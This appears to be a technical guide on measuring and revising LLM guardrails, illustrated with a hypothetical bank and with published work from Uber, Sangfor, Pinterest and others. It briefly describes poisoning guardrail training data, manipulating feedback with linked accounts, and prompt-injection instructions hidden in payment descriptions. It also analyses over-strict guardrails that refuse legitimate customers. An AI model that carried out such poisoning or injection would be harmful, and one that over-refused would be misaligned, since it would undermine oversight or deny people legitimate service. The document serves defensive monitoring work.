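| Checkpoint | Output | Separating customers' messages from the model's answers |
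| Rule | Investment advice | Sending errors to the rule's owner |
| Verdict and score | Block, 0.93 | Choosing which messages to review |
| Policy version | 14 | Explaining an old refusal |
| Detector and main-model versions | 3.2 and 7.1 | Finding what changed when error rates move |
| Delay | 118 ms | Checking the time limit |
| Outcome | Refusal sent; customer asked for a person | Finding out what the customer experienced |

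The outcome needs its own entry because it can differ from the verdict. An application may ignore a "block", or rewrite the answer so that the customer never notices. The conversation number matters because the guardrail, the main model and the chat software often keep separate logs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners described fragmented logging as one of the obstacles in workshops held by the US standards institute NIST.

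### From verdicts to error rates

Uber labels live traffic the same way it labels its production test pool. A judge model labels the traffic without access to the guardrail's verdict, then people review the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. Only these reviewed cases count towards an error rate.

Suppose the bank samples 400 blocked messages, and the judge agrees with 190 of the blocks and disagrees with 210. Reviewers check all 210 disagreements and find 200 false blocks. They also check 50 of the 190 agreements and find five false blocks, which suggests about 19 among all 190. The bank would have missed those 19 if reviewers had checked only the disagreements. In total, the bank estimates that 219 of the 400 blocks, or 55%, were wrong. At 898 blocks a day, that is about 490 wrongly refused messages, or 0.5% of legitimate traffic.

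The reviewers shouldn't see either verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked a judge against human labels, but its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this biases labellers towards agreeing with the judge, and that its sample was too small to rule the effect out.

### Why missed violations are hard to count

False blocks are fairly easy to estimate because more than half of the bank's blocked messages are legitimate. Missed violations are much rarer among allowed messages. The bank allows about 99,100 messages a day, and about 100 of them break a rule, so a random sample of 1,000 allowed messages should contain about one violation and has a 36% chance of containing none.

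A guardrail may still be missing many violations even if a sample of messages contains none. If the share of violations is p, the chance of finding none in n messages is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which the bank also used for false blocks before launch. A sample of 1,000 messages with no violations rules out only shares above 0.3%, or about 300 missed violations a day. The guardrail could therefore be catching 80% of violations, as the bank believes, or only 57%.

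A big enough random sample would be too much work to label. To estimate a share of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to label about 96,000 messages, nearly a full day's allowed traffic.

### Sampling by score

The bank can get more from the same effort by sampling more heavily where violations are likelier. About 3,560 of the allowed messages scored just below the blocking threshold, and these contain about 75 of the 100 missed violations. The other 95,540 contain about 25. Reviewers label 500 messages from each group, and the bank scales the results back up:

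missed violations = Σ (messages in group × violations found / messages labelled)

If reviewers find 11 violations in the high-scoring group and none in the other, the estimate is 3,560 × 11/500, or 78 violations a day. Without the reweighting, 11 violations in 1,000 messages would give an estimate of about 1,090 a day, because suspicious messages make up a much larger share of the sample than of daily traffic.

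A sample of 500 messages is too small to estimate violations in the low-scoring group precisely. If reviewers find none, there could still be about 570 a day, and finding just one would add 191 to the estimate. The bank therefore repeats the exercise every week and pools the results. After 13 weeks, reviewers will have labelled 6,500 low-scoring messages, which should include one or two violations.

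A score from a different model also helps, since the guardrail gives low scores to the violations it misses. The score affects only which messages reviewers label, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every message has some chance of being selected. In a simulation with comments from news sites, Wei and colleagues needed up to half as many labels as with random sampling.

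Pinterest has used the method daily for more than a year to estimate how often users view content that breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that samples weighted by risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. In a simulation, a badly degraded score widened the margin of error by 63% but barely biased the estimate. Relying too heavily on the score widened the margin more, and the most extreme setting made it 2.9 times as wide as the recommended setting did.

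### When a judge does the labelling

Pinterest can collect 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day per policy area because a language model does the labelling. When violations are rare, even a very good judge gives a misleading total. Suppose the bank's judge recognises 90% of the missed violations and wrongly flags one legitimate message in 1,000. If a day's allowed traffic contains 100 missed violations, the judge would flag 90 of them along with 99 legitimate messages, so the bank would count 189 missed violations.

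A standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language models, uses the judge's own error rates. If r is the share of violations it recognises and f the share of legitimate messages it wrongly flags, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

With the right values, this brings the estimate back to 100. But if the bank believed f was 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would fall to 45. Measuring f that precisely takes many thousands of labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one dataset had only three labels of the kind the correction depended on, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

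It is safer for the bank to have people check all 189 flagged messages, which takes about three hours and will find the 90 real violations. The ten violations that the judge missed are still among the 98,900 unflagged messages, so the bank has to keep taking random samples.

### Uber's production error rates

Pal and colleagues report that Uber's guardrail has a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production, "across various agents". Companies have published few other live figures. The paper describes the labelling procedure and defines both rates for its benchmark, but for the production figures it doesn't give the number of messages reviewed, the period, the number of agents or a margin of error.

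It also doesn't say whether the benchmark definitions apply to them. On the benchmark, the false-allow rate is the share of violations that get through. If the production figure is defined the same way, the guardrail stops more than 98% of violations. That would be much better than in Uber's model-selection test, where the chosen model let through 15% of attacks and 5% of out-of-scope requests, though live violations may be easier to recognise. If the figure is instead a share of all messages, it means very little, because a guardrail that blocked nothing would score 0.5% at the invented bank, where 0.5% of messages break a rule.

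The false-block figure is easier to believe, because 300 legitimate messages with no errors are enough to support a rate below 1%. To support a false-allow rate below 2%, Uber would need at least 150 violations with none missed. At the bank's base rate, a random sample would need about 30,000 messages to contain that many. The false-block figure probably leaves out the 2.1% of prompts that Uber rejects for their length, since counting them would push it above 1% if even half were legitimate.

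A bank could reasonably take Uber's figures as evidence that a false-block rate below 1% is achievable, but it shouldn't use the false-allow figure as a target without knowing the denominator.

### Complaints, appeals and other signals

Customer feedback is also evidence, but the customers who give it aren't typical. A participant in the NIST workshops said that people mostly ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. Complaints are especially unlikely to reveal false allows. A customer who is confidently advised to buy a bond fund may be delighted with the advice and not discover for years that it was unsuitable. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between users' confirmed reports and the measured share of views that went to violating content.

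Appeals are more useful for finding false blocks. The fictional bank puts a "this was a mistake" button under every refusal. Suppose 120 of the 898 blocked customers press it and reviewers uphold 108 of the appeals. The guardrail then wrongly refused at least 108 people that day, and reviewers can study their messages straight away. The 90% rate can't be applied to all blocks, because customers with an honest question are more likely to appeal than those who were testing the assistant.

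The bank can use its random sample of blocks to find out who doesn't appeal. Overall, about 22% of wrongly refused customers press the appeal button. If only 5% of those writing in a second language do, a low number of appeals from them doesn't show that the guardrail treats them well. The number of appeals also depends on the button's design, so a redesign that hid the button would reduce appeals and make the guardrail appear to have improved.

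Abandoned chats are harder to interpret because a customer who leaves after a refusal may have given up, phoned the bank, or never had a legitimate question. The bank can learn more by checking whether the same customer calls about the same matter within a day.

Incidents, such as a confirmed leak of another customer's records, are the strongest evidence that a violation got through, but they are too rare to show how often this happens. They are also discovered unevenly. Another workshop participant observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The bank investigates each incident fully and searches the logs for similar cases that nobody reported.

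### Telling drift from a changed model

Drift is a gradual change in what an assistant receives or produces, and it can make earlier error rates invalid. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, found that even moderate shifts in users' prompts were associated with large drops in performance, averaging 73%. They studied language models doing their main tasks, so the size of the drop may not apply to guardrails.

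When an estimated error rate rises, the bank first checks the measurement. Before Pinterest accepts a rise as real, it labels the same sampled items again and sends the ones that most affect the estimate to experts.

If the rise is real, the bank runs two tests on saved material. It puts 500 old messages and answers through the guardrail again. Since the text is the same, different verdicts point to a change in the guardrail, such as a vendor's update. The bank also sends 200 saved questions to the main model with the same system prompt and retrieved passages as before. It asks each question several times because a language model's answers vary even when the input is the same. Answers clearly different from the earlier ones point to a change in the model. If neither test finds a change, the most likely cause is a change in the traffic.

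The checkpoint where a change first appears can also hint at its cause. A new main model changes the answers, so it affects the output checkpoint first. A change in what customers ask appears at the input checkpoint, most clearly in the first message of each chat, because no earlier answer could have influenced it.

The bank should run the test on the main model regularly, even if its contract names a fixed model version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers may change the software and hardware behind a model, or alter the model itself in response to new jailbreaks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 when the chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. It proposes a test using questions for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer in two ways, so even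 a tiny change to the model changes how often it chooses each one. This method costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest of its kind. It detects that something changed, but the bank still has to find out whether the change matters for its rules.

A new main model can also make the judge less reliable. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to the same exam questions, and scored the judges on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could make the better model look worse. After changing its main model, the bank therefore needs fresh human labels before it trusts its judge again.

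Some causes lie outside all of these. If the nightly update of the fee table fails, the guardrail will treat correct new fees as invented and block them. The bank then has to repair the data feed, and retraining the detector would be pointless. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also distinguishes a changed population, which may call for retraining, from faulty data.

Automatic drift alarms detect large changes best. Sandoval and Topcu estimate from a classifier's internal state how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and monitor allowed and blocked traffic separately. Their alarm detected all ten simulated campaigns of unfamiliar content in every run. But the campaign typically made up 11.5% of traffic by the time the alarm first went off, which would be more than 11,000 messages a day at the bank. The method also requires access to the classifier's internals,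 which cloud guardrails don't usually offer.

### The privacy cost of keeping conversations

All these measurements require the bank to keep some of what customers write, including messages that disclose debts, illnesses or violence. Removing names is not enough to make these records anonymous, because research cited by Rao and colleagues shows that timestamps and details of activity can still identify a person.

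Uber's routine metrics contain identifiers and totals but no raw prompts or answers. When Uber keeps text for debugging or refinement, it samples the text, minimises or redacts it, restricts access, and deletes it after a set period. The bank adopts the same four measures, and each has a drawback.

Sampling does the most to reduce the amount of text kept. The bank holds all messages in encrypted storage for seven days, draws its weekly samples, and deletes the rest. But because it samples by score, it is most likely to keep alarming messages, many of which come from victims of fraud or violence. It therefore deletes these messages as soon as reviewers have labelled them, unless they reveal an error.

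If redaction software replaces every account number with the same placeholder, reviewers cannot tell whether an answer revealed another customer's account. The bank therefore uses consistent tags, such as "account A" and "account B", which distinguish the accounts without showing their numbers. The bank never logs full card numbers, because its own rule forbids storing them.

Access limits apply to models as well as people. If the judge model runs on an outside vendor's servers, each review sends a customer's conversation to another company. The bank runs its judge on its own machines, lets only trained reviewers open the text, and logs who reads what.

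Deleting message text conflicts with customers' right to an explanation when they complain months later. The bank keeps decision records, which contain no message text, for two years and sampled text for 30 days. If a customer appeals or complains within those 30 days, the bank keeps the conversation until the case is closed. For later complaints, the records still show which rule and policy version applied, but the bank can no longer check whether the guardrail classified the message correctly.

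## Revising a guardrail already in use

In one week's sample, reviewers at the hypothetical bank confirm 40 false blocks and three missed recommendations of the bond fund. The guardrail may not be at fault, even though changing it is the quickest response. If the assistant quotes last year's fees because its search returns an old table, the fee check should stop those answers, and loosening it would let wrong fees reach customers.

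### Finding out what went wrong

The bank first gives each message and the written rule to two reviewers who haven't seen the guardrail's verdict. If they disagree, the rule is unclear. If they agree with each other but not with the guardrail, the team checks the guardrail's score. A score just on the wrong side of the threshold suggests moving the threshold, provided many other errors fall there too. A score far on the wrong side suggests a problem with the detector. If the reviewers agree with the guardrail, the team asks why the assistant wrote such an answer. The examples in the table are invented.

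| What the team finds | What to change | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disagree, or the rule gives a result its owner didn't intend | The rule | "This fund always recovers" got through because the ban on predicting returns seemed to cover only figures |
| Many errors of one kind score close to the threshold | The threshold | In the savings section of the app, most missed recommendations score just below it |
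| The rule is clear, but the detector is confidently wrong about one kind of message | The detector, by retraining or replacement | The personal-data recogniser masks Polish shop names as if they were people |
| The guardrail is right to block, but has to do so constantly | The assistant or its data | The search returns last year's fee table, so the fee check stops 300 answers a day |
| The verdict follows the rule, or the error is of a kind the bank has already accepted | Nothing | A customer complains that the assistant wouldn't say whether the bond fund suits her |

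Changing nothing is the hardest response to defend after a complaint. But the bank chose a threshold at which the guardrail misses about 100 violations a day, so three missed recommendations are no evidence that it has got worse.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes the same kind of diagnosis in software that checks contracts against a company's policies. A reviewer first decides whether the software misread the text, whether it combined correct readings wrongly, or whether the case needs its own legal interpretation. The reviewer then makes the narrowest correction that works. In one case, every individual reading was right but the formula joining them was wrong, so the team simplified the formula and tested it on the disputed clause and several others with different structures. In another, the rule had fired exactly as written, and the team left it alone because a change could have made it too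 narrow for future contracts. These cases illustrate the method but do not test whether diagnosis reduces errors.

A real fault may not need a new rule. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) has engineers ask whether the mistake would plausibly recur in a different context. If it would, they write a rule or revise an existing one that turned out too broad or too narrow.

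### How Uber revises written rules

Uber mostly improves its guardrail by rewording the allowlists and blocklists, which is cheaper than retraining the model that reads them. A new product feature, a new attack, a shift in traffic or a confirmed error can start a revision, but none of them changes the live policy automatically. Pal and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The live guardrail runs on a snapshot, a frozen copy of the agent's lists of allowed and blocked messages and answers. Later edits to the original lists don't affect it.
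2. The team clones the lists and works only on the clone.
3. A separate program groups the errors in the examples set aside for learning and suggests edits to the draft. It can't change labels, approve its own suggestions or alter the live policy.
4. The team tests the draft on held-out examples from its three pools, against pass marks set in advance for security, usefulness, reliability and speed.
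5. A person reviews the change independently.
6. The new snapshot runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, and the team studies where its verdicts differ from the live policy's.
7. Uber lets it block in a limited rollout, then makes it the active policy.
8. If results get worse at any point, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot.

The same snapshot goes through testing, shadow mode and rollout, so nobody can add an untested edit at the last minute. Uber distributes the snapshot as configuration, so it can change or revert one agent's policy without redeploying the shared software.

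The third step works best with small edits. In *VEPA* (2026), a language model revises an agent guardrail's formal rules, but it can only add, delete, rewrite, split or merge them. Before changing or deleting a rule, the model must check whether any example the guardrail now gets right depends on it. A bank can require the same check of a human editor. Deleting the sentence that lets the assistant explain a product might help the guardrail catch one recommendation it had missed, but also make it block hundreds of harmless explanations.

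A limited rollout is much better at revealing false blocks than false allows. If the invented bank gives a new version to 5% of its customers, that version handles about 5,000 messages a day. At the usual rate, it wrongly blocks 25 of them. If that rate doubled, it would wrongly block 50, and reviewers would notice within a day or two. But those messages contain only about 25 violations. If the guardrail went from missing five of them to missing ten, the results would look much the same, so the bank has to rely on its held-out tests to catch the change.

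Rollback has limits too. Restoring the old lists brings back the fault that prompted the revision, and it doesn't undo changes a cloud vendor has since made to a detector. It also doesn't help customers the bad version has already refused. The bank therefore practises a rollback before each launch, writes down the false-block rate that will trigger one, and uses its decision records to find and contact the people affected.

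### Whether the gains hold on new messages

Uber's allowlist scored better on the PAGE benchmark after the researchers studied its errors there. In an appendix, Pal and colleagues test whether the gain was real. They split PAGE into three parts and scored each version of the allowlist on a part they had not used to write it. They made the third version by studying the second version's errors on part 2.

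| Allowlist | Scored on | Accuracy | False-allow rate | False-block rate | Out-of-scope messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Part 1 | 91.9% | 11.5% | 4.8% | 81.2% |
| One refinement | Part 2 | 96.1% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two refinements | Part 3 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 95.8% |

The first refinement clearly helped. A similar test with two halves gave nearly the same result, with accuracy rising from 92.4% to 96.0%. The benefit of the second refinement is less certain. If each part holds a third of the messages in the main comparison, false allows fell by about eight messages and false blocks rose by about four. Differences of that size could easily arise because one part was slightly harder than another. Scoring all three versions on the same unseen part would have been better.

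The researchers also generated most of the attacks from a single set of templates, so the three parts resemble one another more than next month's traffic will resemble this month's. The test shows that the new wording works on new messages, but it doesn't show whether the wording works on new kinds of attack.

The hypothetical bank might still reject the second refinement, even though accuracy rose at both steps. At the bank's base rate of violations, the change would catch 12 more violations a day but wrongly block about 1,200 more legitimate messages. That is about 100 false blocks for each extra violation caught, and the bank accepts at most 20.

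### How Sangfor retrains its guardrail

Rewording rules doesn't help when the detector can't recognise what the rule describes. The Chinese security company Sangfor handles this by retraining its detector. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which has updated its commercial guardrail since April 2026. The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

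SESG deals with failures caused by new ways of disguising a harmful request and by new categories of harmful content. Sangfor's security team learns of disguises from clients, internal tests and publications. For new categories, software also measures how far each live conversation is from the training data and sends the team any cluster of at least 30 unusual conversations. Revision starts only after a person confirms the failure and writes a description of it, including which similar-looking messages are harmless, with at least 30 examples.

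The system then uses language models to write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new category, each harmless example is on the same topic as the harmful ones and differs only in what it asks for. Without this pairing, the guardrail could learn to block the whole topic. The bank would need similar pairs for its investment rule, because a detector trained on recommendations of bond funds and harmless questions about lost cards might learn to block every mention of a bond fund.

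After other models check the labels, SESG rebalances the batch. It runs the current guardrail eight times on every example and counts an example as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or if the guardrail's average confidence is 0.8 or less. SESG keeps all the hard examples and only some of the easy ones. In the category where the guardrail does worse (harmful or harmless), it keeps one easy example for every four hard ones, and in the other category it keeps one for every two. This is meant to correct the guardrail's tendency to err in one direction without teaching it to err in the other.

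Finally, SESG trains a fresh model on everything it has kept from this round and all earlier ones, and applies a release rule based on F1, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new data and tries again. After a second failure, a person takes over.
- If F1 is at least 95 and no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points, the model goes live.
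- Otherwise, the model gets an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed violations more than false blocks, and then faces the same test.

### What Sangfor's results show

A normal round takes about 16 hours: two of human work, five to generate data, three to check it and six to train. The extra stage adds eight hours. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each threat and handled three or four a month. In the first two months, SESG closed 14 of 15 threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language its data-writing models handled poorly, and staff took over.

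"Closed" means that the model met Sangfor's own pass mark. Ming and colleagues do not report false-block or false-allow rates for live traffic before and after the updates, and they describe no shadow run. The 16 hours exclude the time before a threat is noticed and the final release review. A bank that ran a 14-day trial after each retraining would gain little from saving two days before the trial. The bank could reserve a shorter trial for urgent threats and narrow changes.

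The two hours of human confirmation seem worthwhile. The researchers compared SESG with AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when incoming messages look unusual. AdaptiveGuard never started an update for two of the three new content categories, because the harmful messages looked like ordinary text.

Ming and colleagues tested the rebalancing by training models on different selections from the same batch. They did this for one new content category, which the old guardrail mostly let through, and one new disguise, where it blocked nearly everything.

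| Training examples | New category: caught | New category: false blocks | New disguise: caught | New disguise: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old guardrail) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Whole batch | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard and some easy, rates reversed | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| Hard and some easy, as in SESG | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

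Training only on the guardrail's mistakes was plainly worse, which is a useful warning to teams that retrain only on the errors they collect. (The damage was probably smaller for the disguise than the paper suggests. It reports an F1 of 89.4 for training on hard examples only, which is the same number as the detection rate, but the two error rates imply about 93.6.) But SESG's selection did no better than the whole batch on the disguise, and on the new category it led to only two fewer false blocks out of 399 messages. Its main benefit is a smaller training set, with 2,740 and 2,235 examples instead of 4,000. Every later round trains on these examples again, so the saving recurs.

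The extra training stage ran in two of the six rounds the paper covers. It raised F1 on the new threat from 92.7 to 96.7 in one round and from 93.5 to 98.4 in the other. Without it, neither model would have met the threshold for release.

### Small losses that add up

SESG's release rule compares each model only with the one before it, so a threat's score could fall 5 points in each of five releases, from 97 to 72, without breaking the 5-point limit.

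Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in medical software, where statisticians call it bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulates a manufacturer that kept proposing updates that were slightly worse on one error rate and slightly better on the other, alternating which one got worse. The approval rule tolerated a loss of up to 5 points. When it compared each update only with the last approved version, the share of sick patients the software detected fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and its accuracy on healthy patients fell by about as much. When each update had to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version, detection ended at 77.8%.

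In another simulation, the software improved and then got worse. A rule that compared updates only with the original version let the software lose most of those gains, because even a much weaker version was still better than the original.

Ming and colleagues publish F1 scores for every version of Sangfor's guardrail, so readers can check whether losses have built up there. Each column is one of the six threats, in the order Sangfor added them.

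| Version | Threat 1 | Threat 2 | Threat 3 | Threat 4 | Threat 5 | Threat 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7 | | | | | |
| 2 | 96.1 | 99.0 | | | | |
| 3 | 95.6 | 98.9 | 99.2 | | | |
| 4 | 95.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.6 | | |
| 5 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.4 | |
| 6 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 97.0 |

In version 6, the score for every threat is within one point of its best. This is probably because Sangfor trains each model from scratch on examples of all the threats so far. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that continuing to train an existing model on new threats instead can make it worse at detecting old ones.

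The release rule itself deserves less of the credit. The score for threat 1 fell in three releases in a row. In the paper's scores for version 5 before its extra training stage, threat 1 had dropped again, to 93.8, and the other three earlier threats had each lost 1.6 to 2.0 points. The rule permitted all of these losses. The extra stage ran only because the new threat had scored below its required 95, and it happened to repair the older threats' scores as well. Six releases is also a small sample. On a separate set of attacks that the researchers reproduced from a published method, F1 fell by 4.3 points over two releases and then recovered only one point.

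The invented bank therefore compares each candidate with the best earlier result on every test as well as with the live version. This slows updates, since a good one may fail because of a single lucky past score. The bank also has to replace old test messages as customers' questions change. Feng and colleagues found that even their strict rules failed when two versions kept switching places as the better one.

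### Accepting only updates that lose nothing

Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, describe a simple way to prevent small losses when updating guardrails made of written rules. Their system accepts an update only if F1 stays the same or rises, and otherwise goes back to the previous rules.

Lattice looks for gaps by running a general safety check beside the company's own rules. When only the general check flags a conversation, a language model writes harder variants of it, and Lattice broadens, narrows or adds rules to handle them. The researchers tested this on 100 conversations about ethics, starting with rules built for conversations about social behaviour. Lattice found eight gaps, wrote 24 test conversations and made five updates, and F1 rose from 86% to 93%.

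This gain probably overstates what a company would see on new conversations. The text of the paper mentions a held-out set, but the published algorithm calculates the final score on the same conversations it searched for gaps. The initial rules had a proper test, with an F1 of 93% on the 100 conversations used to write them and 91% on 652 new ones. The method is meant for unlabelled live traffic, but calculating F1 requires labels, so a company would still need people to supply them.

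Even a strict limit on F1 can let through a change that harms many customers. For example, a guardrail tested on 50 violations and 50 legitimate messages might miss seven violations and wrongly block seven messages, for an F1 of 86.0%. An update that misses one violation and wrongly blocks 14 messages has an F1 of 86.7%, so Lattice would accept it, even though the false-block rate doubles from 14% to 28%. At the bank, that would mean about 14,000 more wrongly blocked messages a day. SESG's rule has the same weakness, with 5 points of extra room. The bank sets separate limits for false blocks and false allows in each language.

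With only 100 test conversations, one lucky verdict can make a slightly worse set of rules look slightly better. Small losses can therefore add up even when the company draws a new test set each time.

### Fitting the guardrail to the last incident

After the sentence "this fund always recovers" gets through, the bank's team might ban the word "always" in any answer about funds. The ban would stop that sentence from getting through again, but it would also block "you can always ask an adviser" and miss "this fund has never let anyone down".

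Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, offer the best-tested remedy. Their guardrail learns from users' reports of mistakes by turning them into general rules, but it doesn't use a general rule until enough reports support it. For each rule, the system works out how reliable the rule is likely to be at the least, given the reports for and against it. With s supporting reports and none against, the score is

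score = 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

A rule takes effect when its score reaches 0.55. With no reports against it, a rule needs five in favour, because four give a score of 0.549 and five give 0.607. With one report against it, it needs seven in favour. Where similar cases have different right answers, the system also writes narrow rules for each side, and these take effect immediately.

In simulations of 5 to 10 days on three benchmarks, LiSA raised F1 from 0.818 without any learning to 0.962. Most of its advantage over simpler methods came from the narrow rules, and F1 fell to 0.931 without them. The evidence requirement made little difference when all reports were correct. When the researchers reversed a random 20% of the reported labels, F1 was 0.917 with the requirement and 0.854 without it. A rival method that turned reports directly into general rules scored 0.936 with correct reports and 0.857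 with the reversed labels.

When one customer's records reach another customer, the bank blocks that exact fault immediately instead of waiting for five reports. It waits to add any broader rule until the team understands the cause.

### Manipulated feedback

Random mistakes are easier to withstand than deliberate ones. Five people, or one person with five accounts, could file the five reports LiSA requires, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be linked or systematically wrong in ways their simulation leaves out. Retraining is also vulnerable, and *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training examples can make a guardrail block many harmless messages or let many harmful ones through.

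Sangfor keeps its human confirmation step partly to make the system hard to poison, though Ming and colleagues did not test whether this works. Uber's limit on examples from any one source is also a sensible precaution, but neither company has published a test attack on its own process. As a further precaution, the bank's "this was a mistake" button only puts a message in a reviewer's queue, and several appeals from linked accounts count as one. The bank also keeps a set of test messages that never came from customers, so an outsider can't influence both the revised guardrail and the test it has to pass.

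### Rules that only ever tighten

Without deliberate review, a guardrail tends to get stricter over time. A confirmed leak leads to a meeting and a new rule, but a customer who has to phone because the chat assistant refused her request doesn't prompt a meeting. Anyone who removes a rule also risks being blamed for the next incident.

Direct measurements of how guardrails grow as they are revised are lacking, but some exist for the written rules that developers give to AI coding agents. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer tracked one project's rules for 41 days. The text grew 3.5-fold in the first 18 days. The developer then cut it by 32% by hand, but it grew 27% by the end of the 41 days. A length limit on the main rule file didn't stop the growth, because the rules moved to other files.

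Adding rules to a policy can also introduce errors. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that corrections appended one after another often conflict with older rules and overturn verdicts that were already right. Its proposed system, LEDGER, checks exceptions before prohibitions. During training, it makes the model name the rule behind each verdict, so it can count how many errors each rule has fixed and caused, then revise or delete the bad rules. In tests on hate speech, implied bias and consumer contracts, LEDGER improved accuracy and reduced false positives for particular groups.

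Other systems clean up their rules in similar ways. *RuleChef* (2026) has a language model review the rules periodically, merge near-duplicates and remove those that do more harm than good. While building its first set of rules, Lattice merged similar ones and deleted any that had never fired, which cut the number from 23 to 6 as F1 rose from 82% to 93%. This shows that a short list can work well, but not how much of the improvement came from deletion, because Lattice was also rewriting the rules at the same time.

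The bank shouldn't delete a rule just because it never fires, since it could lose its check for other customers' records. For rules that do fire, the bank can compare the number of false blocks with the number of violations stopped. Suppose an emergency rule blocks 60 messages a day, and reviewers find that one is a violation and 59 are legitimate. If the bank accepts up to 20 false blocks to stop one violation, it should remove the rule.

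Two habits make it more likely that someone will do this counting. The first is setting an expiry date. Every emergency rule at the bank lapses after 90 days unless its owner renews it with figures like these. A lapsed rule runs in shadow mode for two weeks before the bank deletes it, so the team can see what it would have blocked. Rules against irreversible harms have no expiry date.

The second is scheduled loosening. Once a quarter, the bank samples recently blocked messages and works out which ones a slightly higher threshold would have let through. If those include more than 20 legitimate messages for each violation, it puts the higher threshold through the normal release process. The review takes some time but exposes no customer to harm before the rollout. However, it can underestimate the risk, because attackers who gave up under the old threshold may come back once the bank loosens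 it.

No published study appears to have tested either habit on a guardrail. The evidence for removing rules comes from LEDGER and similar systems, which delete a rule because of its record rather than its age. A bank that adopts expiry dates should therefore count the lapsed rules it later has to restore.

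## Dividing control between a central team and product teams

The hypothetical bank's card assistant was its first. A few years later, the bank has 12 assistants that together handle about 400,000 messages a day. One does bookkeeping for small firms, another helps fraud investigators search accounts, and a third prepares investment advisers for client meetings. Each assistant has a product team that knows its users, and the bank also has a small central team for AI safety. The bank has to decide which guardrails each team controls.

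If the central team writes one policy for all 12 assistants, every assistant gets the same protection and an auditor needs to read only one document. But the card assistant's ban on investment advice would make the advisers' assistant useless, and a rule limiting answers to the signed-in user's data would stop a fraud investigator from seeing a suspect's account. If the central team loosened both rules to suit every assistant, the card customers they were written for would be less protected.

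Separate policies fit each team's product better but leave gaps. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a payment description, and the card team responds by adding a check on tool responses. The other 11 teams may not hear about the attack until it reaches them.

The usual compromise is for the central team to set a mandatory minimum for every assistant and for each product team to add rules for its own.

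### What belongs in the minimum

A rule belongs in the minimum if it is right for every assistant. The invented bank's minimum includes a prompt-injection check on text from outside the company, a ban on full card numbers in chats and logs, and a log entry for every verdict. The bank leaves rules on investment advice, fees and scope to the product teams.

The central team can also require a rule without dictating its content. Each product team at the bank must have a written scope, a limit on false blocks and a named owner for every rule, but the bookkeeping team decides what counts as bookkeeping.

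If product teams can only add restrictions to the central minimum, that minimum has to be lenient enough for the assistant with the most unusual legitimate traffic. A violence filter strict enough for a savings assistant might stop fraud investigators from discussing a robbery, and they would have no way to loosen it. With a more lenient minimum, the savings team can still add a stricter filter of its own.

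### Organisation-wide enforcement in Amazon Bedrock

AWS announced general availability of a mandatory minimum of this kind on 3 April 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). Large customers usually spread their systems over many AWS accounts, grouped into one organisation under a management account. An administrator in the management account names a guardrail in a policy and attaches the policy to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*). Bedrock then runs the guardrail on the prompt and the answer whenever one of those accounts calls a model.

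Product teams can't edit a guardrail enforced through an Amazon Bedrock policy. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, the guardrail must belong to the management account, and the policy must point to a numbered version rather than a draft. The management account can let a delegated administrator manage the policies.

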